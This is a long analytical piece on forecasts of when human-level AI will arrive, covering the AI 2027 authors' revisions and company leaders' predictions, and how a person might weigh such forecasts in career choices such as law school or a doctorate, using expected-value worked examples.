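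Kokotajlo uses the grades to forecast. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. A commenter on Second Thoughts objects that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which AI improves much as it has been and another, starting in early 2027, in which it suddenly takes over most office work. So far the authors have been able to grade only the first. A good grade on that story is some evidence that they understand the technology, but many people who reject the second story would have agreed with most of the first.

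### How the authors' dates moved

AI Futures Project has published a history of its two main forecasters' median dates for AGI, which it defines as TED-AI. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
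| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027, then 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 because events were running behind the scenario. Lifland also cited the corrections to their model and evidence that AI was helping programmers less than he had thought. In early 2026 both moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizon kept growing quickly. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, when Kokotajlo gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and his colleagues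 all expected it in 2027 if nobody slowed down.

Changing a forecast is not in itself a sign of failure, and some of the later dates would have been reasonable even without bad news. If a forecaster gives AGI a fair chance of arriving in a particular year and it doesn't arrive, the median moves later even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. This probably explains little of the move to later dates in 2025, since neither man seems to have thought AGI likely that year.

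Lifland's record is more worrying. Between 2021 and April 2025 he changed his forecast date five times, each time to an earlier one. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next change should make it now, so repeated changes in the same direction suggest that he was reacting too slowly. He has said that he used to adjust for a bias towards early dates among people who work on AI safety, and in hindsight he seems to have adjusted too much.

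Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks people who have given at least two dated forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts to earlier dates, and in 2025 most moved them to later dates. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it to an earlier date. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters define AGI differently and the post rounds the dates of their forecasts. They were also reacting to the same AI models, so their changes were not independent.

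### Company leaders' dates

Company leaders' claims are easy to misquote, and the original wording often affects the grade.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Mostly late |
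| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | True at Anthropic, by Amodei's account, but not everywhere |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 2027 to 2029 | Open |

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. Fortune (2024) quotes him guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. In the same interview, according to BusinessLIVE (2024), he also said "probably next year, within two years", which would allow him until April 2026. Both dates have passed. By January 2026 he was predicting the same thing for that year or the next, so the predicted wait had hardly shortened in 21 months. Fortune had noted in 2024 his history of such delays, including a Mars landing he had once promised by that year.

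Altman's forecast was roughly right about programming but too early about other occupations. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) quotes the forecast from his blog. It contains the word "may", so strictly it could hardly be wrong. But OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, promised that ChatGPT would fill in paperwork and book hotel rooms, as Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Agents of that kind did not become widely used in 2025, but agents for programmers did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year by the following February.

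Amodei's claim about code is the hardest to grade. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, without limiting this to any company. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed, which is right if he meant code in general. He also said in the 2025 talk that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how, so people who remember him predicting the end of programming jobs in 2025 are mistaken.

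He has become less confident in his larger prediction, which he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. In March 2025 he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that it would arrive within two to four years. Eleven months later he gave it about a 50% chance of arriving within one to three years. Both ranges end in early 2029. Anthropic has officially predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, which is only months away. Redwood Research gave that prediction about a 6% chance.

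### Older forecasts

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date. A common prediction, whatever the year, was that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

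This is a good reason not to trust a date merely because an expert gives it. But Kokotajlo's forecasts since 2021 don't follow the old pattern of postponing the date as the years pass. His median was 2029 in 2021 and about mid-2029 in April 2026, so the expected wait shrank from eight years to three, though that doesn't show that he is right.

Forecasts of narrower achievements have been more accurate. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their estimates "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy analysed a later Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters were therefore already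 underestimating benchmark progress before the current boom, but their underestimates of revenue seem to be new.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions he published in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says, half-jokingly, that Kokotajlo "got it all right". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also lists errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the flood of effective AI propaganda he expected did not appear.

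Of the failed forecasts, Geoffrey Hinton's about radiology is probably the most relevant to someone choosing a career. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. AI Forecast Ledger lists this forecast as missed. A student who took his advice would have given up a profession that still employs people ten years later.

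### From benchmarks to human-level AI

A person can forecast benchmarks very well and still be wrong about human-level AI by decades. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on the questions about 2025, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as two people who disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, a disagreement that no FrontierMath score could settle.

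The lack of a large effect on output and employment doesn't settle whether AGI is near either. Todd expected AGI fairly soon and still wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Anyone who expected AGI in 2050 would have said the same, so the forecast was right but supports both views equally. Unchanged employment would be a real test only if AI could do most office work.

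Revenue is more informative, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. Patel once remarked that models become impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI early predict, but become useful only at the slower rate predicted by those who expect it late. Epoch AI thinks the revenue figures count against the claim about usefulness, since revenue has grown faster than either group expected. Second Thoughts, however, calls AI revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for systems that could do everything their benchmark scores suggest.

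The strongest evidence against the early dates is data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with these data. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. These gaps are far larger than Redwood Research's two- to threefold estimate, perhaps partly because Redwood's figure is for 50% success.

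A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every four months, performance on real work at OpenAI is about 20 months behind performance on the benchmarks, which would move a mid-2028 forecast to early 2030. That assumes the gap stays the same, but Naam finds that it widened between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but another year of such figures would test the early dates more directly than further gains on FrontierMath, where AI has almost no room left to improve.

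## How can one person turn conflicting forecasts into probabilities for a decision?

The physicist titotal, who found errors in the model behind *AI 2027*, thinks people should not plan their lives around such forecasts at all. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objects most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on its predictions, and titotal found neither in the *AI 2027* model. titotal declined to offer a better forecast, expecting it would only make people overconfident, and advised choosing plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI.

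Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, argues in the AI Futures Project's response that nobody can avoid the question. Someone who starts law school and refuses to speculate about AI is acting as if human-level AI were far away, while avoiding every expensive commitment because the future is uncertain means acting as if it were close. For important decisions, Lifland starts from an explicit model and adjusts the result by intuition. He thinks even a vague opinion about dates, with no numbers, is much better than none.

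The two agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. The AI Futures Project also recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and warns against actions that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong. Lifland objects that "extreme uncertainty" could mean almost anything. If human-level AI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of arrival by the end of 2039 would be 1.3%, and most people could ignore it. Giving even a little weight to what researchers at AI companies expect makes the chance many times higher.

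Lifland seems right about this. No plan protects against every possibility, and people can't sensibly choose which ones to protect themselves against without some idea of how likely each one is. But titotal's criticism is a good reason to distrust any decision that would change if a probability moved by a few percentage points.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, accepts the technical criticism but argues that most people react too little to AI. Staying in the same job is also a bet, and losing that bet may be worse than preparing for something that never happens. The essay defends some people's hedges, such as putting off having children for a few years, on the grounds that they do no irreversible damage. That seems too relaxed, since some couples who wait a few years will no longer be able to have children.

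The essay is more convincing when it argues that there may be no safe compromise. In AI policy, someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between these plans could work badly whether AGI arrives early or late.

Under Mowshowitz's test, a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence not arriving in 2027, or if it depends on superintelligence arriving that year and has no fallback. He was writing mainly about plans for making AI safe, but the test also suits personal plans. Leaving a profession with no way to return fails if superintelligence does not arrive in 2027. A ten-year commitment that has no way out and pays nothing until the final year fails if AI can do the work by 2028. The test rules out the worst plans but usually leaves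 several others, and it is hard to choose among them without probabilities.

### Three illustrative views

The table gives three sets of probabilities for the arrival of human-level AI, which here means AI that can do most office work at least as well as the experienced people who do it now. These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts.

| View | By the end of 2029 | 2030 to 2039 | Later or never |
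|---|---|---|---|
| Short view | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Long view | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Mixed view | 32.5% | 20% | 47.5% |

The short view is close to that of Lifland and colleagues. Its 60% consists of a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, which is the middle of their 35–65% range for TED-AI, and ten percentage points for 2028 and 2029. Their range assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and on that assumption they would probably add more than ten points for those two years. The short view adds only ten because the three views are meant as overall probabilities, which have to allow for a possible slowdown.

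The long view follows the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. The institute published no figure for 2029, but spreading the 20% evenly from the date of the survey puts about 5% before the end of 2029 and 15% in the 2030s. In the long view, the chance of AGI before 2028 is only 1%, because someone who expects AGI around 2050 presumably thinks it less likely next year than in 2029. Mowshowitz would call this a clear mistake, since he thinks everyone should give superintelligence in 2027 a chance large enough to matter.

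The mixed view is the simple average of the other two. Weighting them equally is a judgement, made mainly because neither side's record shows who is right about human-level AI. Recent progress has surprised both the panels of forecasters and the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI once combined forecasts in a similar way. Its staff members each judged how much they trusted each model or forecaster, and Epoch averaged their judgements into weights, which it warned readers not to take too literally.

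The result depends heavily on the weights. With a quarter of the weight on the short view, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is 19%, and with three-quarters it is 46%. The method of averaging also matters. With equal weights, the simple average is 32.5%, while taking the geometric mean of the two views' odds, another common method, gives 22%. The simple average suits someone who thinks one side is roughly right but doesn't know which, and it makes the probabilities easier to revise later.

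The mixed view's median date is about 2038, but planning for that date would be a mistake. The view gives the 2030s only a 20% chance, less than it gives either of the other periods, and neither side thinks arrival in 2038 is especially likely. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord found that considering other people's forecasts widened his own range. His median moved later, but his probability of very early arrival also rose.

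The short and long views differ partly because TED-AI and LEAP's AGI are defined differently. For personal planning, the best milestone is the one after which the plan would stop working. Ord chose transformative AI as the milestone in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* because it would probably disrupt any plan that had not produced results by then. For most people, that milestone comes some time after the dates in the table.

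### From arrival to a changed job

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the adoption lag between the time when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the lag is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He guesses ten years because personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster.

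A commenter on Astral Codex Ten multiplied together Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and his 25% chance of a lag under three years, and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. This is a useful first calculation, but it leaves out some other ways that could happen, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a lag of 18 months.

The next table includes those routes. It assumes that arrivals are spread evenly within each period. It also assumes that the chance of adoption rises evenly to 25% over the first three years after arrival, then evenly to 50% by the tenth year, and no further before 2040.

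| View | Human-level AI by the end of 2029 | AI does half of knowledge work by then | Human-level AI by the end of 2039 | AI does half of knowledge work by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short view | 60% | 11% | 85% | 38% |
| Long view | 5% | Under 1% | 20% | 7% |
| Mixed view | 32.5% | 6% | 52.5% | 22% |

So even someone who holds the short view might think it unlikely that AI will be doing half of office work by 2030. The figures depend heavily on Alexander's guess about the lag, and on the assumption that the lag is unrelated to the date of arrival. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, it will probably be because AI research has accelerated sharply, and much more capable systems could follow before most firms have adopted the first ones. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will become obviously smarter than the best human experts in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. Such systems could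 probably organise their own adoption, so the lag might be much shorter under the short view than in the table.

A forecast about half of all knowledge work also describes an average, and one person's job may change much earlier or later. A technical lead who commented on Alexander's post said that tickets that used to take a week now take an hour of meetings and two hours of supervising Claude. A commenter at a state agency replied that nothing had changed there in 18 months. AI can also affect applicants years before it affects staff at the same firm. Another commenter said that their company no longer hires junior engineers but will probably keep the ones it has, because firing people is so unpleasant.

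Automating part of a job can increase employment for a while. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd gives the example of cash machines, which halved the staff needed at each bank branch. Branches became cheaper to open, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only when customers started banking on their phones. Someone using the three views should therefore replace Alexander's lag with a guess for their own occupation, and ask whether hiring, pay or the number of jobs would change first.

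### A deliberate slowdown

Governments or AI companies could also deliberately delay human-level AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, was ahead of its competitors at the time.

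Amodei made more specific proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period. It has also delayed a training run, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

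In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much each measure would delay AI. The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's model and are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
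| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | |

Delays of this length would hardly affect the three views. A five-month delay would move only about two percentage points of the short view's probability from 2028–29 into the 2030s. The same delay would affect a forecast for 2027 alone much more, cutting the short view's 50% to about 29% if that probability is spread evenly over the year.

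Only a slowdown of several years would change most personal plans. The AI Futures Project wants one, and thinks it would need an agreement between the United States and China. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the US government decided to seek one today. He thinks that decision would be very out of character for the Trump administration. If the chance of it were 20%, the overall chance of such a pause would be 3%. But Alexander also gives a 50% chance that a disaster or near-disaster will make people as afraid of AI as the September 11 attacks made them of terrorism, before AI becomes impossible to stop. A pause would presumably be much more likely after that.

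### Expected value, regret and keeping options open

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an accountant can buy a retiring colleague's client list for $100,000. The list will bring in $40,000 in total if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2029, $120,000 if it arrives in the 2030s, and $180,000 if it arrives later or never. After the purchase price, the accountant loses $60,000 in the first case, gains $20,000 in the second, and gains $80,000 in the third.

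Under the mixed view, the expected value of buying is

0.325 × (−$60,000) + 0.20 × $20,000 + 0.475 × $80,000 = $22,500.

Buying means a loss of $19,000 under the short view and a gain of $64,000 under the long view, so it has a positive expected value unless the weight on the short view is above 77%. This partly answers titotal, because an accountant who is unsure whether the right weight is 40% or 60% can still decide. If the break-even point were 52%, between those two weights, the calculation would be nearly useless.

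An expected-value calculation gives a $60,000 loss the same weight as a $60,000 gain. Someone whom the loss would bankrupt should give it more weight or refuse the risk altogether.

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice for what happened. If the accountant buys and human-level AI arrives by the end of 2029, the regret is $60,000. If the accountant doesn't buy and it arrives after 2039 or never, the regret is $80,000. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would therefore buy. This rule needs no probabilities, which may appeal to people who share titotal's doubts. But it leads to the same choice whether early arrival has a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so it is a poor guide for anyone with even a rough idea of the odds.

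Often the best choice is to pay for more time. Suppose the colleague will keep the offer open until the end of 2027 for $5,000, and the list will earn just as much if the accountant buys it then. The accountant buys it only if human-level AI has not arrived by that date.

| Choice | Short view | Long view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | −$19,000 | $64,000 | $22,500 |
| Pay $5,000 and decide in a year | $6,000 | $59,600 | $32,800 |
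| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Waiting has a positive expected value under both the short view and the long view, and it is the best choice under the mixed view. It is valuable because it avoids a $60,000 loss if AI arrives in 2027. That has a 25.5% probability under the mixed view, so waiting is worth up to $15,300. In practice, waiting usually costs more than the fee, because the accountant might lose a year's income from the clients, or some of the clients might leave.

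Two people with the same probabilities can also reasonably make different choices. Todd told Qureshi that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest dates, because a senior government official can influence AI policy now, while a new graduate may first need years to build skills. The skills might be useless if human-level AI arrives in 2027, but building them may still be the graduate's best option.

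### Revising the probabilities

Suppose that 2027 ends without human-level AI. The short view gave that a 50% chance and the long view gave it 99%. To revise the weights, multiply each view's old weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then divide by the total. Starting from equal weights, the new weight on the short view is

(0.5 × 0.50) ÷ (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.34.

The weight on the short view therefore falls from 50% to 34%. The result hardly depends on the long view's exact figure, and would still be 34% if the long view's probability of arrival in 2027 were 3%.

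The probabilities within each view also change, because the chance of arrival in 2027 is now zero under both. Under the revised mixed view, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 32.5% to 9%. The chance of arrival in the 2030s rises from 20% to 27%, and the chance of arrival later or never rises from 47.5% to 64%.

Many people who hold the short view would reject a fall to 9% as too steep. The fall is this large because the short view gives 2028 and 2029 only ten percentage points in total. If AI research were still visibly speeding up at the end of 2027, they could reasonably say that AI was a year late and put far more than ten points on 2028. The reason for a late arrival also matters. With a deliberate five-month delay, the short view would have given 2027 only a 29% chance, and the weight on the short view would fall to 42% rather than 34%. Human-level AI could also exist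 inside a company for some time before the public knew about it.

The same rule works for any event, and the revision is larger when the two views' probabilities for the event are further apart. Suppose a leading company starts to rely on AI alone for its research in 2027, which had a 70% chance under the short view and a 10% chance under the long view. The weight on the short view rises from 50% to 88%. Most AI news is almost equally likely under both views, so it changes the weight much less. For example, if a new model sets a benchmark record that was 95% likely under the short view and 85% likely under the long view, the weight rises only from 50% to 53%.

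By this standard, another study like METR's at a different company would be a good reason to revise the probabilities, as would another year of data on the tasks that AI can complete in companies' own work. But a forecaster's change of mind is new evidence only if it is based on something new. Someone who has already revised their probabilities because of METR's report shouldn't revise them again just because another forecaster cites it.

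Changing a plan can be expensive, unlike changing a probability. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mostly for good reasons, but someone who had rearranged their life each time would have paid for three changes: slowing down in December 2025, speeding up in April 2026 and speeding up again in November.

A plan is therefore worth changing only when the probabilities have passed its break-even point by enough to cover the cost of switching. The accountant, whose break-even weight is 77%, has no reason to act when the weight on the short view rises from 50% to 60%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* similarly distinguishes writing a plan, which takes little effort, from carrying it out, and warns readers not to cash out all their savings because of a prediction that may be wrong.

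O'Reilly's *What If AI in 2026 and Beyond* describes scenario planning, in which people imagine very different futures, look for strategies that would work in any of them, and then watch for early signs of which one is happening. Someone could write down a few signs in advance, such as their employer no longer hiring junior staff, and decide how they would respond to each. Having this plan would make them less likely to overreact to a week of dramatic news.

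A person can also revise too slowly, as Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters did before November. Reviewing the probabilities on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, reduces that risk. Someone making an irreversible decision should also review them just beforehand.

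## Does it still make sense to begin long training, or is it time to change career?

Long training costs money now and pays it back over decades, so it loses more value than most plans if human-level AI arrives early. In Eli Lifland's law-school example, from the AI Futures Project's reply to titotal, a student sees about a 10% chance that AGI will arrive during the degree, in which case they would regret having gone. The student expects to be glad of the degree if AGI arrives later, and so decides to enrol. A 10% chance of regret supports that decision, but it leaves out the chance that AGI arrives soon after graduation, before the lawyer has had the years of higher pay needed to cover the cost of the degree.

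### A law degree under the three views

Suppose a student starts a three-year degree at the beginning of 2027. It costs $240,000, including the pay the student gives up, and then adds $40,000 a year until AI removes the advantage. If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2029, the student gets nothing back. If it arrives in the 2030s, the student gets five years of extra pay ($200,000), and if it arrives later or never, thirty years ($1.2 million). Under the mixed view, the expected extra pay is

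0.325 × $0 + 0.20 × $200,000 + 0.475 × $1,200,000 = $610,000.

A payment in 2050 is worth less than the same payment today, because money received today can earn a return in the meantime. Discounting at 5% divides each payment by 1.05 for every year the student waits for it. At the start of the degree, five years of extra pay is worth about $150,000, and thirty years about $531,000.

| View | Expected extra pay, undiscounted | Expected extra pay, discounted at 5% | Discounted gain after the $240,000 cost |
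|---|---|---|---|
| Short view | $230,000 | $117,000 | −$123,000 |
| Mixed view | $610,000 | $282,000 | $42,000 |
| Long view | $990,000 | $447,000 | $207,000 |

The last column slightly overstates the cost because it treats all of it as falling at the start. On these figures, the degree is worth starting for the money alone unless the student gives the short view more than about 63% weight. Without discounting, the break-even weight is 99%. Discounting takes $328,000 off the mixed-view figure, almost exactly the difference between the long and short views at 5%, so the choice of discount rate matters about as much here as the AI forecast.

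The student needs six years of extra pay to recover $240,000, or nearly nine with discounting. So under the mixed view, the degree has a 52.5% chance of losing money, even though its expected gain is positive.

Lifland's hypothetical student, with a 10% chance of AGI during the degree, gives a weight of only about 9% to the short view. The expected extra pay is then $417,000, so enrolling is an easy decision. But on the short view alone, which is closer to Lifland's present one, the student should not enroll.

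### What would change the answer

The next table alters one assumption at a time and gives the discounted gain after costs.

| Change to the example | Short view | Mixed view | Long view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$123,000 | $42,000 | $207,000 |
| The pay advantage lasts seven years after AI arrives | $6,000 | $122,000 | $238,000 |
| The degree costs $120,000 in total | −$3,000 | $162,000 | $327,000 |
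| The student leaves after a year if AI has arrived | −$43,000 | $83,000 | $209,000 |
| The student waits a year and starts only if AI has not arrived | −$10,000 | $90,000 | $190,000 |
| The chance of getting the better-paid job is 19% lower | −$145,000 | −$11,000 | $122,000 |

Adoption lag matters most to someone who expects human-level AI soon. A seven-year lag would give the student about five years of extra pay if AI arrives by 2029 and twelve if it arrives in the 2030s, enough to turn a large loss into a very small gain. Law could plausibly have a long lag, since courts and regulators decide who may practise it. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 can therefore still have a financial case for law school.

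AI can also remove the advantage of a qualification without removing the job. In his interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, Todd gives the example of London's taxi drivers, who used to have to memorise the city's streets. Now that anyone with a car can drive for Uber, about three times as many people work as drivers, for about 20% less pay. Todd suggests that nurses with AI help might likewise take over work that needs a doctor today, which would benefit nurses and patients but hurt someone nine years into medical training.

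A scholarship helps under every view. Under the short view, the degree pays off only if its total cost is below $117,000. If AI arrives early, the cost may be less than $240,000, because that figure includes pay given up from an office job that AI might have eliminated anyway.

Leaving after a year saves $160,000 if each year costs the same. Under the mixed view, waiting a year before starting does slightly better, and under the short view it avoids most of the loss. Under the long view, the wasted year costs only about $17,000. A student whose law school will hold a place until 2028 should probably find out how much the deposit is.

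The calculation should also include how much the student enjoys studying law. Under the short view, studying law breaks even for a student who would pay $41,000 a year to do it instead of working. Under the mixed view, it is not worthwhile for a student who would pay more than $14,000 a year to avoid it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The last row of the table comes from the most detailed evidence so far on AI and jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than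 if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it for help with their work. One possible explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge from experience more useful.

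Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the study does not establish that AI caused this shortfall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to nine points and became hard to distinguish from chance. Perhaps employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, though the researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree. Some of the differences between occupations began around the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, and the shortfall is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys.

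Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Tucker (2026) also report fewer people entering junior jobs. Several studies from 2025 found no general fall in employment in exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues (2026) found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Employment rose by 6% over the period in the payroll sample as a whole and by 4% in its most exposed fifth of occupations.

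A shortage of graduate jobs hurts a prospective student whatever its cause, but an ordinary hiring slump might end before the student graduates, while a shortage due to AI would probably get worse. If new lawyers faced the same 19% shortfall, and their chance of getting the better-paid job fell by as much, the law degree would lose money under the mixed view. A 15% fall in that chance would be enough. The study measured a group of occupations rather than law itself, so a student would do better to ask how many of last year's graduates from a particular school found jobs as lawyers.

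Todd warns against taking much comfort from today's employment figures. If the share of a job that AI can do grows eightfold each year, it goes from 0.5% to 4%, then 32%, and then everything, so the effect is hardly visible until shortly before AI can do the whole job. This assumes that AI's share of real work grows as fast as the length of tasks it can do in tests. OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI give some reason to doubt that.

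### Doctorates and leaving university

A doctorate usually takes longer than a law degree, but a stipend makes each year cheaper. Suppose it takes five years and costs $30,000 a year in lost pay. The graduate gets no benefit if human-level AI arrives by 2029, three years of extra pay if it arrives in the 2030s, and 28 years otherwise. To break even at a 5% discount rate, the doctorate would have to raise pay by about $66,000 a year under the short view, $25,000 under the mixed view and $16,000 under the long view. Some doctorates in AI might raise pay by $66,000, but most in other subjects surely don't.

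Phillip Isola, who runs an AI research group at MIT, still encourages students to start a PhD. *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026) argues that doctoral students can change direction whenever their subject does, and that their skills transfer to many kinds of work. Isola also expects society to want people who deeply understand each part of a problem, even if machines become smarter than they are, and thinks becoming an expert will take almost as long as it always has.

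The freedom to change direction is an advantage over law school, where the curriculum is mostly fixed. But Isola is writing for students of AI, and his answer to how they will earn money depends on their being in that field. Chu (2026) argues more broadly, in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, that governments and companies will highly value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it. They may well do so, but it doesn't follow that five years of doctoral research is the most efficient way to become such a person.

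Both Isola and Bessis, in *Letter to a PhD student*, come closer to the argument from enjoyment. Bessis thinks the best answer for most doctoral students is the selfish one, that they would rather do a PhD now than get a real job. For a student who feels that way, and would happily give up $30,000 a year for it, it hardly matters when human-level AI arrives.

AI can make a career less enjoyable as well as less well paid. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports an October survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, mostly graduate students. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since the summer, while 9% said they had become more likely. About 77% felt less motivated to do research. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be very unhappy and six said they would be very happy. Romero notes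 that moods are changing by the week and that people may not act on them. The most upset mathematicians may also have been the most likely to respond.

*How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, an online discussion from around 2022, includes several accounts of people who changed their plans. A recently qualified doctor in India had decided against specialist training that would take more than ten years, and was trying to emigrate to a country rich enough to support people whose jobs disappear. The doctor thought AI was less likely to arrive slowly than fast, but planned for a slow arrival because savings and citizenship would make little difference in a fast one. This is a sensible way to use a forecast, because a decision can matter most in a future that isn't the most probable one.

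Others in the discussion changed their plans very little. One planned to keep an ordinary job, retire early and then work on AI safety, mainly because giving up that plan would have caused more anxiety. People who had never thought about when human-level AI might arrive were unlikely to join the discussion, so we can't judge from these accounts how common such changes are.

Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* describes a student who left MIT because she feared that AGI might kill everyone before she could graduate. Her fear wasn't about earnings, so a calculation of lifetime pay doesn't address it. Someone who leaves to work on preventing that outcome may have a good reason if a useful job is available, but leaving without one gives up the degree without reducing the danger.

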